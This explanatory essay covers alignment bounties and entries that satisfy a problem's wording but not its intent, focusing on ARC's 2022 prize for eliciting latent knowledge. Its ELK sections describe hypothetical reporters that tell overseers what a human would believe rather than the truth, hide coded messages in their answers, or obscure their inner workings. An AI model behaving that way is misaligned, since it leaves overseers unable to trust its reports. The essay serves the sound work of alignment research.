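# Alignment bounty entries that meet the wording of the problem but miss its intent

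## What an alignment bounty pays for, and how an entry can satisfy the words alone

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users actually want, even when the systems are too capable for people to check their work step by step. The field is young, and researchers can often describe a problem before they can define every term in it. Some publish such problems as contests and offer money for solutions.

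An alignment *bounty* is money that someone offers in advance to whoever solves a stated research problem in alignment. With a bounty, a small group can reach mathematicians and programmers it could never hire, and pay them for results rather than credentials. The *setter* states the problem, offers the money, and usually judges the entries too. In alignment, the setter tends to be a small research organisation or a couple of independent researchers.

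The *problem statement* is the published description of what entrants must do to be paid. The *intent* is what the setter wanted to learn or obtain, as far as the stated motivation and any later clarifications reveal it. A *letter-only entry* satisfies the problem statement but does not serve the intent. Such entries often use a *degenerate solution*, which works only because some quantity is zero, infinite, constant or otherwise extreme in a way the setter did not have in mind. For example, a filter that blocks all mail would satisfy a bounty for a mail filter that lets no spam through.

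Entries like that mail filter are not typical of alignment contests. The documented contests contain many borderline rulings and several restated problems, but no plainly degenerate entry appears to have won a top prize. A clean case is easier to find outside the field, in a 2001 bet about data compression. The condition there concerned only a count of bytes, whereas alignment setters have to write conditions about less precise things, such as whether a model honestly reports what it knows, the subject of a 2022 prize.

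### Goldman's $5,000 compression challenge

Comp.compression was a public discussion group on Usenet, the network of text forums that predates the web. Gailly (1999), in *comp.compression Frequently Asked Questions (part 1/3)*, complained that claims of a program that could shrink any file, including random data, had taken up more of the group's discussion than any other subject. No such program can exist, and we can prove this by counting. There are 2^N different files of exactly N bits, but only 2^(N−1) + 2^(N−2) + … + 1 = 2^N − 1 shorter files. A program that shortened every N-bit file would have to turn two different files into the same short one, and no decompressor could then tell which to restore.

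*Compression of random data* (2015) reproduces Mike Goldman's offer of a $5,000 prize from the group's FAQ. The contestant chose a file length, and Goldman generated a data file of that length and sent it. To win, the contestant had to send back a decompressor and "a compressed file" that together took up fewer bytes than Goldman's file and could restore it. Each contestant paid a $100 deposit, which Goldman would return only to someone who met the challenge.

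Patrick Craig took the bet. Toohey (2025), in *Coding challenge goes wrong*, tells the story secondhand but quotes from the emails. In March 2001 Goldman agreed that Craig could send "several compressed files" instead of one. Craig asked for a file of 3 megabytes, cut it into 219 pieces, and dropped one character at each place where two pieces met. His decompressor joined the pieces in order and put the missing character back between them.

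The character was a "5", judging from Goldman's later complaint. Suppose a "5" stands at position 1,000 of the original. Craig ends one piece just before it and starts the next just after it, so the two pieces together are one byte shorter than the original text they cover. The decompressor writes out the first piece, then a "5", then the second piece, and so on. It needs no list of where the missing fives go, because one goes between each piece and the next. The computer's file system records each file's name and length, so it supplies the order of the pieces and where each one ends without adding to their size.

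Every cut saves one byte and the decompressor costs 156 bytes, so Craig was ahead from the 157th cut onwards. He had no shortage of places to cut, since a random file of that size contains any given byte value about 12,000 times. By his own count the original was 3,145,728 bytes, the pieces came to 3,145,528 and the decompressor to 156, for a total of 3,145,684. That is 44 bytes under the original. (The figures in Toohey's account do not quite tally: 219 pieces have 218 joins, while the byte counts imply 200 deleted characters. Either number is above 156.)

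Craig would have lost if the boundaries had counted toward his total. In random data, the next occurrence of a given byte value is 256 bytes ahead on average, and even the best possible code needs about 9.4 bits to record that distance. Deleting the byte saves only 8 bits, so each cut adds more than a bit overall, as the counting proof would lead one to expect. The method appears to save space only because the agreed measurement left out the 9.4 bits.

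Goldman refused to pay and, according to Toohey, threatened legal action. He argued that "no compression has occurred" because Craig had moved data from the file into another part of the file system, where the end-of-file marks took up at least as much room as the fives they replaced. Craig did not dispute how his entry worked, but replied that "The Challenge had nothing to do with compressing data". The task as worded was to rebuild the original file from several files and a decompressor whose total size was less than the original's, and he had done so.

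The quarrel became public, and a thread about it titled "I took the $5000 Goldman Challenge" spread from comp.compression to a cryptography group. *Cryptography-Digest Digest #177, Volume #14* (2001) includes a message from that thread dated 18 April. One participant quoted by Toohey sided with Craig, arguing that Goldman had himself been trying to trick somebody naive into an unwinnable bet. Craig eventually withdrew his claim and let Goldman keep the $100. According to Toohey, Craig had wanted to show how dangerous a carelessly worded challenge is.

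In his defense, Goldman could cite the newsgroup's FAQ, where Gailly had written that if a decompressor needs outside information, such as a file name or a bit length, the bits for that information count toward the compressed size. The FAQ also mentioned a program from a 1993 obfuscated code contest that hid data in a file name, so this kind of trick was at least eight years old. But Goldman had not included the rule in his offer, and a newsgroup's FAQ does not bind the parties to a bet just because both could have read it.

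Goldman had also removed the best protection in his own wording by allowing several compressed files. With one decompressor and one compressed file, an entrant can exploit only the boundary between them, and the position of one boundary in three million bytes can carry about 22 bits, less than three bytes. Each extra file adds another boundary, so that limit no longer applied. Craig seems to have the better case on the terms as Goldman had amended them, but Goldman has the better case on what a compression contest is for, and that combination makes the entry letter-only.

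Craig's entry made a couple of hundred ordinary cuts and saved a modest number of bytes, so it was not degenerate. Gailly's FAQ includes the degenerate version as a warning. In that version, the entrant reads the whole input as one enormous number, uses that number as the name of an empty file, and claims that the compressed size is zero.

### Entries that only look similar

Most entries can be sorted by whether they meet the wording of the problem statement and whether they serve its intent. A letter-only entry meets the wording without serving the intent, and people confuse it with entries in the other categories.

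A wrong solution does not meet the wording of the problem. Gailly's FAQ includes several examples, such as the method for which Matthew Burch applied for a patent in December 1997 and which he publicly admitted was flawed a few days later. A setter can reject an entry like that without considering the problem's intent. Craig's files, by contrast, did restore the original, and Goldman never claimed otherwise. If a setter calls an entry that meets only the wording "wrong", the entrant has good reason to object, because the fault is a mismatch between the problem statement and its purpose, and the entrant chose neither.

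An unexpected but good solution meets the wording of the problem and serves its intent in a way the setter did not foresee. Suppose Goldman had produced his data with a faulty random number generator, and a contestant had spotted the pattern and used it to shrink the file, counting every byte of outside information. Goldman might have felt as ambushed as he did by Craig. So the fact that an entry is surprising or took little work is not evidence that it meets only the wording. Setters offer bounties partly in the hope that an outsider will find a short solution they have missed.

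The faulty generator also shows how much the judgment of an entry depends on knowing the setter's intent. If Goldman wanted to see whether anyone could shrink his file, that contestant gave him what he wanted. But if he wanted to test people's claims to compress *all* files, a win through a bad generator doesn't test those claims. His offer, as the FAQ prints it, states no purpose, so the reader has to guess it from the surrounding text. People who set alignment bounties more often explain why they want an answer, which makes their intent easier to establish, though not always easy.

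A partial solution doesn't meet the wording of the problem but helps with its intent. In the compression bet, an example would be a method that actually shortened the random file by 100 bytes but needed a 120-byte decompressor. It would have missed the condition by 20 bytes and still interested everyone in the group. Some setters reserve a smaller, partial prize for such entries. A letter-only entry, by contrast, has a claim to the full prize but teaches the setter little beyond how to word the problem better.

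If a setter conjectures that a statement holds in every case, and an entrant finds that it fails in a degenerate case where some quantity is zero, the entrant has disproved the conjecture as worded. The bounty depended on that wording, even if the setter cared only about ordinary cases. Whether the result serves the bounty's intent depends on what the setter meant to do with the conjecture.

### Missing clauses, elastic terms and misplaced targets

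Goldman's offer was loose in three separate ways, and each calls for a different repair.

The simplest gap was a **missing clause**, a condition that the setter took for granted and did not write down. Goldman's offer didn't mention file names, file lengths or the number of files. *Compression of random data* notes another gap, which Craig did not use. The offer didn't specify the decompressor's programming language, and a high-level language has large built-in routines that a contestant can call with a few characters, so code that nobody counts does part of the work. Goldman also didn't forbid a decompressor that downloads the original file.

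A setter can usually close a gap with one sentence, but noticing the gap is harder. Under the *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a program's score is the compressed size of a fixed text plus the size of a zip archive that holds the decompressor and any other files it needs when it runs. A zip archive stores the name and length of each file, which takes dozens of bytes per file, so Craig's 219 pieces would have wiped out his saving. Steve Tate's wager, which the FAQ prints just before Goldman's, also had no rule about file names, though its other terms were tougher. The contestant had to hand over the decompressor before seeing the data, and then shrink the file by at least 20 percent. Craig's method could not have come near that, since deleting every "5" from a random file removes about 0.4 percent of it.

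An **elastic term** is a word that two competent people can apply differently to the same entry. "Reasonable" and "new" are the usual examples in prize rules. In Goldman's offer, the elastic term was "compressed". Goldman took a compressed file to be the product of compression, while Craig took it to be any file the decompressor is given as input. "Size" was also elastic, because it can mean the number of bytes in a file or the space the file occupies on a disk, and Goldman's remark about end-of-file marks switched between the two.

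Setters can define such a word or give examples of what would count. They often can't define it fully, particularly in alignment, because a good definition is part of what they hope to buy. They then need to settle who decides what counts. Goldshteyn (2006), in *Hutter prize entries*, asked why the list of entries had disappeared from the pages of the Hutter Prize, another compression contest. Matt Mahoney, who had taken the information down, answered that there was controversy over what the rules were and who, if anyone, had won, and that Marcus Hutter would decide both points, "since it's his money". That rule is workable, but entrants have to trust a judge who saves money by rejecting entries, and it is more useful to them if they know it before they start work.

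The hardest fault to repair is a **misplaced target**, a condition that does not serve the setter's purpose even when somebody meets it fairly. Suppose Goldman did want to silence the people who claimed they could compress everything. Their claim was about all files, but his test used only one. *Compression of random data* points out that the counting proof therefore does not apply, because a contestant needed to shrink only a single file and could tune the method to that file after seeing it. Toohey calls the feat mathematically impossible, but it was only very unlikely. A random file can by luck contain enough repetition to shrink, and a contestant who received one could have won honestly, with every boundary and file name counted, using a program that made almost every other file longer. Goldman would have lost $5,000 without learning anything about universal compressors.

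To fix that, the setter has to ask for something else, because neither an extra clause about file names nor a fair-minded judge will help. Before publishing, the setter can check for this fault by imagining an entry that wins without trickery and asking whether it would give them what they meant to pay for. There is a separate dispute about whether to offer a prize at all for a problem that fails this check or whose central terms can be stretched.

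## The 2022 prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was then about a year old and had two researchers, offered prizes for ways to train an AI model to report honestly what it knows, including facts that the people asking cannot check. Nearly all the central terms of the problem were open to interpretation. An entrant could win without a full solution by proposing a method that ARC could not defeat with an objection it had already published, so the judges mostly had to decide whether an objection was new.

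### A diamond, a camera and two kinds of answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets the problem in an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The building has so many sensors and actuators that people can't operate it themselves, so an AI system does. The system is built around a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

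A thief might take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video still looks good. To predict this video, the predictor has to represent the screen somewhere in its internal calculations, but people see only the video. Such information is the predictor's latent knowledge, and *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) means getting the predictor to report it.

The obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers could train it only on easy scenes, where people are sure of the right answer, and hope that it also answers honestly about hard ones. But two different reporters would answer correctly on all the easy scenes. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the situation into human concepts and answers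 from that. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe. When the thief puts up a screen that nobody can detect, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the people labeling the training scenes make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake.

To make the difference precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. A direct translator would check the points until it found the diamond, then set the human's variable to match. The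 human simulator would copy over only the actions and the video, and fill in the rest as a person would.

ARC tests ideas through a two-role game. A *builder* proposes a training strategy, and a *breaker* looks for a *test case*, a description of how the predictor and the world might work, in which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. The test case can be unlikely as long as it is possible. For example, the builder might penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that simulating a person is more complicated than translating. The breaker then supposes a predictor that tracks billions of particles, so that picking out the diamond takes a longer program than simulating a person. In that case the penalty favours the human simulator, and the builder has to propose another strategy.

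### What counted as a new counterexample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the contest's terms in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. Entrants had to specify a training strategy that "handles all of the counterexamples that we've described so far". ARC explained that, for such a strategy, "the breaker would need to specify something new about the test case". It promised $5,000 for any proposal that met this requirement, and $50,000 for one that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or required a new idea to break. Other good proposals could earn an amount in between.

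The announcement also lists nine features that a strategy must handle all at once, unless the entrant can argue that some are impossible. Several make honest answers hard to compute, because translating between the two Bayes nets can be arbitrarily complex and take arbitrarily much computation, while simulating the human takes little. Others make deception hard to catch. In some situations a model can predict what a person will believe before it has worked out the truth, and after successful tampering there may be no further action that would reveal it.

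ARC awarded the prizes at its discretion and told entrants that the rules "aren't fully precise". To make up for that, it invited people to email a rough outline and promised to try to reply with a verdict ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify".

The list could also grow. If several people submitted a similar idea, ARC might post it in the comments with a counterexample, which every later entry also had to survive. A strategy could therefore be worth $5,000 one week and nothing a few weeks later, even though the wording of the prize condition stayed the same. ARC had already extended the list this way before the contest opened, when it paid four people between $1,000 and $5,000 each for earlier proposals and added the counterexamples that broke them. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes one hope behind such proposals, that covert tampering will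 resemble tampering people can see. The last feature on the contest's list rules this out by supposing that there is undetectable tampering that doesn't resemble detectable tampering in any way a human could understand.

The term "counterexample" was ambiguous. In the builder and breaker game, a counterexample consists of a test case and a bad reporter that the training would produce in it. A strategy might force the breaker to describe a new test case, or only a new bad reporter in the old one. Under the gloss, which refers to "something new about the test case", only the first should count. But ARC went on to tell entrants that "you just need to come up with a strategy that requires a new counterexample", which an ordinary reader would take to cover both. Most of the difficult rulings depended on this difference.

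ARC took more care over "honest", which could have caused as much trouble. It limited the problem to straightforward questions where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. One reader asked about a world in which people use "Is there a diamond in the room?" to mean "Do I believe there is a diamond in the room?" ARC answered that only an unambiguous failure counts against a proposal, and that a failure is ambiguous if it might come from a badly put question. This put the burden of proof on the breaker, so an entrant could not lose over a quibble about meaning.

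### Rewarding answers that vary

One group of entrants started from the example of a thief who puts a screen in front of the camera to hide the theft. Two scenes can then look identical on camera even though the diamond is present in only one. A human simulator gives the same answer for both scenes, while a direct translator gives different answers. These entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for instance by measuring how hard the answers are to predict.

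Entropy is the usual measure of how much a reporter's answers vary. If a reporter answers "yes" with frequency p and "no" otherwise, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits, which is 0 when the answer never changes and 1 when "yes" and "no" are equally frequent. In an example with invented numbers, which are not ARC's, a thief has taken the diamond in 5 percent of the scenes where it looks safe, and a person watching such a scene would be 90 percent confident that the diamond is there.

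- A plain human simulator always answers "yes" and earns 0 bits.
- An honest reporter answers "no" in 5 percent of scenes and earns about 0.29 bits.
- A reporter that samples from the person's belief answers "no" at random in 10 percent of scenes and earns about 0.47 bits.

The reward favours the honest reporter over the plain human simulator, as its inventors wanted, but the random reporter scores higher than both. In the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the random reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a "random seed", since that state contains many details unrelated to the diamond. People have no doubts about the easy training scenes, so the reporter has nothing to randomise there and still gets full marks.

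The figure of 0.47 bits depends on the person being underconfident. With a belief of 95 percent, the random reporter would only tie with the honest one, and the tie would go to whichever is simpler and faster to run, which the contest's list lets the breaker assume is the human simulator. At 99 percent, the random reporter would earn only 0.08 bits and lose. But a reporter could ignore the person's degree of belief and toss a fair coin whenever the person has any doubt, which earns a full bit. An honest reporter can match that only if thieves succeed half the time.

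ARC gave the best proposals of this kind an honorable mention, worth $1,000, on the ground that it had already listed the counterexample. The counterexample is not among the nine features, which describe predictors, people and tampering, not reporters that randomize their answers. The closest match in the announcement is a general warning that the breaker will look for cases where "you get what you train for". This fits well enough, since a reward for variation produces variation. ARC's list also included its report, a later post and anything it had added in the comments, so the ruling may well be right, but it was hard for an outsider to know exactly what was on the list.

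A second group of honorable mentions went to entrants who tried to recognise the human simulator by what it contains. A reporter that simulates a person should be easy to convert into a good predictor of human behaviour, so they proposed penalising any reporter that another model could convert into one. The breaker responds with a scrambled human simulator, which gives the same answers but whose inner workings are of no use to anyone. ARC mentioned indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling a program so that its code reveals only what the program does, but added that cruder scrambling would be enough.

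One reader objected that the method requires an absurd amount of computation, citing an estimate of about 10²⁷ years to scramble a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. ARC replied that scrambling multiplies the computation only by a constant factor, while the breaker may assume that honest translation takes more computation than human simulation by any factor. This follows from the contest's list. It also means that practical limits on computation could give an entrant little help, because the breaker could always assume a larger gap.

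### Hidden messages, and the line between $1,000 and $5,000

The most popular idea among the prizewinners was to reward useful answers instead of merely varied ones. ARC lists 16 people or teams under it. In the usual version, a second AI model uses the reporter's answers to estimate the predictor's internal state, and the reporter earns a reward when the estimate is accurate. Random answers no longer earn one, because a model with limited computing power can't do much with them.

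The first way to break this is steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. A reporter can answer "Yes" or "Yes, it is", and the choice between them can carry one bit that has nothing to do with the diamond. Twenty such choices can pick out one of about a million messages, whereas an honest yes-or-no answer in the invented example above carries only 0.29 bits. The reporter can also give arbitrary, coded replies to questions that people can't answer themselves. Either way, a human simulator with a code in its answers can be more useful to the second model than an honest reporter.

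Proposals that failed for this reason received an honorable mention but no prize. ARC explained that such channels are essentially always available and "didn't represent a substantive additional assumption".

Other entrants anticipated this problem. They removed any choice of phrasing from the answers, or allowed only questions with very few possible answers. They also checked that answers to different questions were consistent, so that a reporter could not make each one up separately. To get past these checks, the breaker has to imagine a reporter that invents an entire world, consistent with the video and with itself, and hides its message in the choice of world. That may take too much computation in general, so the breaker has to suppose that the world contains details that can be varied with little computation. ARC's simplest example is whatever is happening on the dark side of the moon,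 which no other answer depends on. ARC called this "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world" and paid at least $5,000 for proposals that could be broken only in this way.

The two rulings are consistent if the gloss is the real rule. Simple steganography is new behavior by the reporter in the same world, while the harder kind requires a new fact about the world. But the announcement does not use the word "substantive". An entrant who relied on the broader phrase, "a new counterexample", could fairly have said that none of the nine features mentions hidden messages and that the breaker had to think of them. Such an entry arguably met the wording, but ARC judged it by how much the breaker had to assume.

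ARC had advertised prizes from $5,000 up, but it also gave honorable mentions of $1,000, which let the judges pay something for work that fell short of the bar as they understood it. Part of the contest's stated purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and ARC also hoped to find people to hire. An entry could serve both purposes even if the first objection defeated it.

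### "Not technically the same counterexample"

The entries that came closest to winning by meeting only the wording of the problem were based on which parts of the predictor a reporter uses. Christiano and colleagues had already considered penalizing reporters that rely on "downstream" parts, which the predictor computes late, such as the finished video. This would penalize a human simulator, which needs what the viewer sees, more than a direct translator, which needs the events that caused it. The idea fails when the predictor can compute what a person will believe before it computes what is true.

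Several entrants penalised a reporter for reading many of the predictor's internal values, or *activations*, rather than for reading "downstream" ones. If the reporter can choose which activations to read, this strategy fails in much the same way, since it may take fewer activations to determine what a person will believe than to determine the truth. ARC wrote that the two cases are "not technically the same counterexample, although they have identical structure", and that it was therefore "a little bit ambiguous" whether to award a prize. ARC never had to settle the point in general, because most of the proposals had other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample.

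Judging entries by the broader phrase would have been expensive for ARC, because a builder can take almost any broken strategy, change the quantity it penalises, and force the breaker to rewrite the old counterexample to fit. Each rewritten counterexample is technically new, but nobody learns anything from it. ARC had limited the cost in advance by telling entrants that several proposals from one person might not earn much more than the best one alone. That warning did not cover different people who each submitted one such variation, so ARC could rely only on its discretion to limit those payments.

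Most of the other prizes fit the gloss, because to break the proposal ARC had to add something to its description of how a predictor might work:

- Some entrants allowed the reporter to read only a small, fixed set of activations for each question. This fails if the predictor keeps its information as a list of claims in an internal language, so that a given fact has no fixed place.
- Sam Marks, whose $20,000 was the largest award of the first round, is the only winner ARC lists under a penalty for sudden jumps. Imagine a series of thefts in which the screen goes up ever faster, until it fits between two frames of the camera. The human simulator's answer flips at that point although the world has barely changed, and the direct translator's does not. The penalty fails if the predictor's own state is discontinuous, as it would be if the state were a set of sentences where inserting the word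 "not" reverses a fact.
- Other entrants trained a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, so that each honest reporter would need only a small change to fit the next predictor. This fails if a stronger predictor brings in an entirely different way of modelling the world, for which the translation has to start from scratch.
- Another idea was to compress the predictor's state until it could answer questions but no longer reveal what a person would believe. ARC admitted that it was not clear whether its counterexample was computationally feasible, and counted that in the proposal's favour.

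Abram Demski's prize fits the pattern less well. He proposed using the reporter to make small changes in the predictor's state, as if the answer to some question had been different, then checking whether the reporter's other answers changed plausibly. One of ARC's counterexamples is a reporter that monitors a fixed part of the predictor for signs of interference and, when it finds them, simulates what a person would say about the altered scene. This counterexample relies mostly on the reporter's strategy and assumes little about the world that was not already on the list. But the strategy is far more intricate than a choice of phrasing, and ARC seems to have considered how hard a counterexample was to find as well as what it assumed.

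An argument that followed the results shows how much the judges had to take on trust. An anonymous entrant called P had won $10,000 in the first round and got an honorable mention for another proposal. Instead of going from the predictor's state to an answer, as was usual, a model would learn which states go with each answer. To answer a question, it would pick the answer that best accounts for the actual state. P wrote that nobody had a counterexample to the proposal. ARC had filed it with those that rely on a second AI model, and P pointed out that a hidden code would only lower the model's score, because the model loses points for any departure from the true distribution of states.

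The ARC researcher who replied conceded that he had misremembered the entry and might have misunderstood it. After several rounds, he sketched a counterexample modelled on the one for downstream variables. He said that the sketch was not yet a formal description and that this proposal seemed somewhat harder to break. Whether P should have received $5,000 depends on whether the sketch can be completed and whether the resulting counterexample would count as new. Under the rule, the judges in effect have to justify a rejection by producing a counterexample, and they could not do that carefully for all 197 proposals.

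### Entries that left out a requirement

Some proposals avoided the counterexamples by solving an easier problem. They most often dropped the requirement of *competitiveness*, that the honest system be nearly as capable as the one developers would otherwise build, at a similar cost. Christiano and colleagues worry that AI systems that choose plans by their predicted results, even when humans can't understand the plans, may be very effective, and that somebody will then deploy them despite the risks. A remedy that makes the AI much weaker doesn't prevent this, because the people it is meant for would not use it.

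An entrant could easily miss the competitiveness requirement because the announcement doesn't state it as a condition of the prize. It is implied by the description of the human's Bayes net, which covers everything that people could understand with AI assistants trained on a limited computational budget.

One contestant proposed rewarding the AI for having concepts like ours. A model whose neurons correspond to diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one whose neurons nobody could interpret, leaving little to translate. ARC replied that an existing counterexample covered this. The best predictor might use thoroughly alien concepts, and developers who insisted on human ones would lose out to those who didn't. The proposal might work in practice if the loss was small and developers coordinated, but ARC was not looking for a solution of that form. Also, if the reward depends on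 researchers finding a neuron interesting, training will produce neurons that look interesting but need not play any part in the model's calculations.

The contestant replied that if human simulation always takes less compute, every proposal has to push the AI towards something that takes more, and asked why ARC had disqualified this one in particular. ARC answered with rough numbers. Suppose that training the reporter takes 10 percent as much compute as training the predictor. Doubling the reporter's compute would then add only about 9 percent to the total, whereas changing how the predictor learns puts its entire performance at risk. Being competitive in this contest therefore mainly meant leaving the predictor's training unchanged, a much clearer rule than anything in the announcement. ARC did not apply the rule mechanically. In the results, it considered a strategy that would train the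 predictor to hand over part of its work to a model of human reasoning, and rejected it for a different reason.

Other readers asked what would happen without the requirement. One asked whether ARC would consider the problem solved if computing power were unlimited, since the objection to having AI assistants teach people everything the predictor knows is that it requires too many resources. ARC guessed that the strategy would still fail, but said that the counterexamples "get weirder". Another reader asked for any strategy that works, even if it greatly reduces capability. ARC suggested training the model to predict what humans would predict instead of what will actually happen.

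A model that only predicts human predictions is a degenerate solution to ELK. It does not have to represent anything that people don't already believe, so there is no latent knowledge to elicit, and the two kinds of reporter give the same answers. This avoids all the counterexamples by removing the situation in which they arise. The setter described this solution in reply to a question, rather than an entrant proposing it to claim a prize. The competitiveness requirement, which entrants found the hardest to see, rules it out and so kept the problem from being trivial.

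Proposals for better sensors had similar difficulties. One contestant suggested fitting the diamond with a chip that sends cryptographically signed signals as long as it stays in the vault. Another reader replied that he would take the diamond and leave the chip behind, cutting off the slice it was attached to if necessary. The contestant suggested more chips, but a thief could look for a way around each new defense, and ARC was interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering. Proposals to train in realistic simulations, where the right answers are known, again raised the problem of competitiveness. ARC doubted that anyone could build simulations good enough for the resulting predictor to keep up with one that had learned from the real world.

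### What ARC paid, and where the problem stands

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000 prize. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also considered, at least at a high level, and ARC was surprised by how many entrants converged on the same ones.

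ARC wrote that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and "no doubt made plenty of mistakes" in judging the entries, and that for lack of time it did not plan to correct the mistakes. It also warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent signal about a proposal's value, because many interesting ideas had not met the condition for one.

ARC also admitted to slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest, and the payments are compatible with that. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 30 proposals submitted before 14 January earned $70,000 in total, or about $2,300 each. (Holden Karnofsky would have received another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.) If the final total includes that round, as it appears to, the other 167 proposals earned $204,000, or about $1,200 each. The judges may have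 become stricter, but later entrants also had more published counterexamples to deal with, and deadlines tend to bring in hasty work, so the totals alone can't show why the average fell.

For its next prize, in 2023, ARC chose two questions about matrices that it could state mathematically. It also continued to work on ELK. Before the contest, Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least to have a clear idea of why the problem is hard. After the contest, Mark Xu still thought a full worst-case solution was plausible and put the chance at perhaps one in three.

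The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then changed its approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using scenes without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted video shows a diamond, then testing whether the same reason applies to a new scene. If the diamond appears on camera for some other reason, that is a warning, and nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts to notice it. This requires a theory of what counts as a reason inside a neural network. One part of that theory is how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent until there is evidence that they are connected. ARC described this part on its blog as "currently central" to its approach to ELK.

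By May 2025, people outside ARC were discussing difficulties in its newer programme. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) concentrates on low probability estimation, the task of working out how likely a model is to do something very rare. An equally clear public statement from ARC on ELK in 2026 is hard to find, so it is uncertain how much of ARC's current work still aims at the problem it offered prizes for.

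## The 2023 prize for two matrix completion problems

Most of the hard rulings in the ELK contest depended on what ARC meant by a new counterexample. On 3 May 2023, ARC offered $5,000 for each of two problems that it could state almost entirely in mathematics (Paul Christiano, 2023, *Prizes for matrix completion problems*). Both concern how quickly a computer can fill in a partly blank table of numbers. They are a good test of whether stating a problem mathematically prevents entries that meet its wording but miss its intent.

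### The two questions

A symmetric matrix M is *positive semidefinite* (PSD) if it has no negative eigenvalues. Equivalently, vᵀMv, the sum of M_ij v_i v_j over all rows i and columns j, is never negative for any real vector v. Covariance matrices are the standard example. A covariance matrix has the variances of some random quantities on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. It is PSD because vᵀMv is then the variance of the sum of those quantities weighted by v, and a variance cannot be negative.

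A *PSD completion* fills in the blanks of a partial matrix so that the whole is PSD. Suppose three quantities each have variance 1, the second has covariance 0.9 with each of the other two, and the covariance of the first and third is blank. Any value from 0.62 to 1 gives a PSD completion. With a 0 in the blank, the variance of "first minus second plus third" would be 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, which is impossible.

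Some partial matrices have no completion. For example, four quantities with variance 1 cannot each have covariance 0.9 with the next if the first and fourth have covariance 0. We can picture the quantities as arrows of length 1, where the covariance of two quantities is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Neighbouring arrows are about 26 degrees apart, so the first and fourth can be at most 78 degrees apart, but a covariance of 0 requires 90 degrees. The conflict appears only when we consider all four quantities together.

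In Question 1, the entrant receives m entries of an n × n matrix and has to decide whether a PSD completion exists. In Question 2, the entrant receives a full matrix A and a list of m positions, and has to find a PSD matrix that agrees with AAᵀ in those positions. AAᵀ is itself PSD, so a completion always exists, and the obvious answer is to compute all of AAᵀ and submit it.

The time limit rules that out. Christiano asked for algorithms that run in time Õ(nm), where the tilde means that we ignore factors that grow only like a power of a logarithm. Each entry of AAᵀ takes about n multiplications, so m entries take about nm, and all n² entries take about n³ by the ordinary method. If n is 10,000 and m is 100,000, that is a billion multiplications for the m entries and a trillion for the whole matrix. In effect, Question 2 is whether we can complete the matrix in little more time than it takes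 to calculate the known entries.

Christiano also allowed an algorithm to wrongly treat a matrix as PSD as long as every eigenvalue was at least −ε, for a small constant ε. He offered the same $5,000 for a proof that no algorithm is fast enough, and smaller prizes for partial progress or for help in "realizing we should give up on it".

### Why ARC wanted a fast completion

The questions came from the part of ARC's newer work on ELK that tries to formalise the presumption of independence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines a *heuristic estimator* as a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at its value. Unlike a proof checker, which leaves a statement undecided until it has a proof, a heuristic estimator always gives a number and revises it when it receives another argument.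 ARC hoped to use such estimators on quantities that are too complicated to calculate exactly, like the variance of a neural network's output.

In a simple case, a network multiplies n independent inputs, each with variance 1, by a matrix A. The covariance matrix of the outputs is then AAᵀ. A fast estimator can calculate only some entries of AAᵀ and must guess the rest. Under the presumption of independence, the natural guess for an unknown covariance is 0, but in the example with three quantities that guess led to a variance of −0.6. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had found the same problem in one of their fast algorithms, which could give a negative estimate for the average of a square, and they called fixing it their "current research priority". A good answer to Question 2 would have fixed it in this simple case.

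### Adding the diagonal

In the first version of Question 1, Christiano did not say that the m entries included the diagonal. This had a precedent in *Polynomial Instances of the Positive Semidefinite and Euclidean Distance Matrix Completion Problems* (Laurent, 2000), which defines the problem with only some of the diagonal entries known. But leaving the diagonal free makes some cases trivial.

Suppose the three off-diagonal entries of a 3 × 3 matrix are 1, 3 and −2, and the diagonal is blank. In each diagonal position, put the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row:

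| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | **4** | 1 | 3 |
| row 2 | 1 | **3** | −2 |
| row 3 | 3 | −2 | **5** |

For this matrix, vᵀMv equals (v₁ + v₂)² + 3(v₁ + v₃)² + 2(v₂ − v₃)², which cannot be negative. The same method works for any matrix with a blank diagonal (any other blanks can be filled with 0), so the answer to Question 1 is always yes for such matrices.

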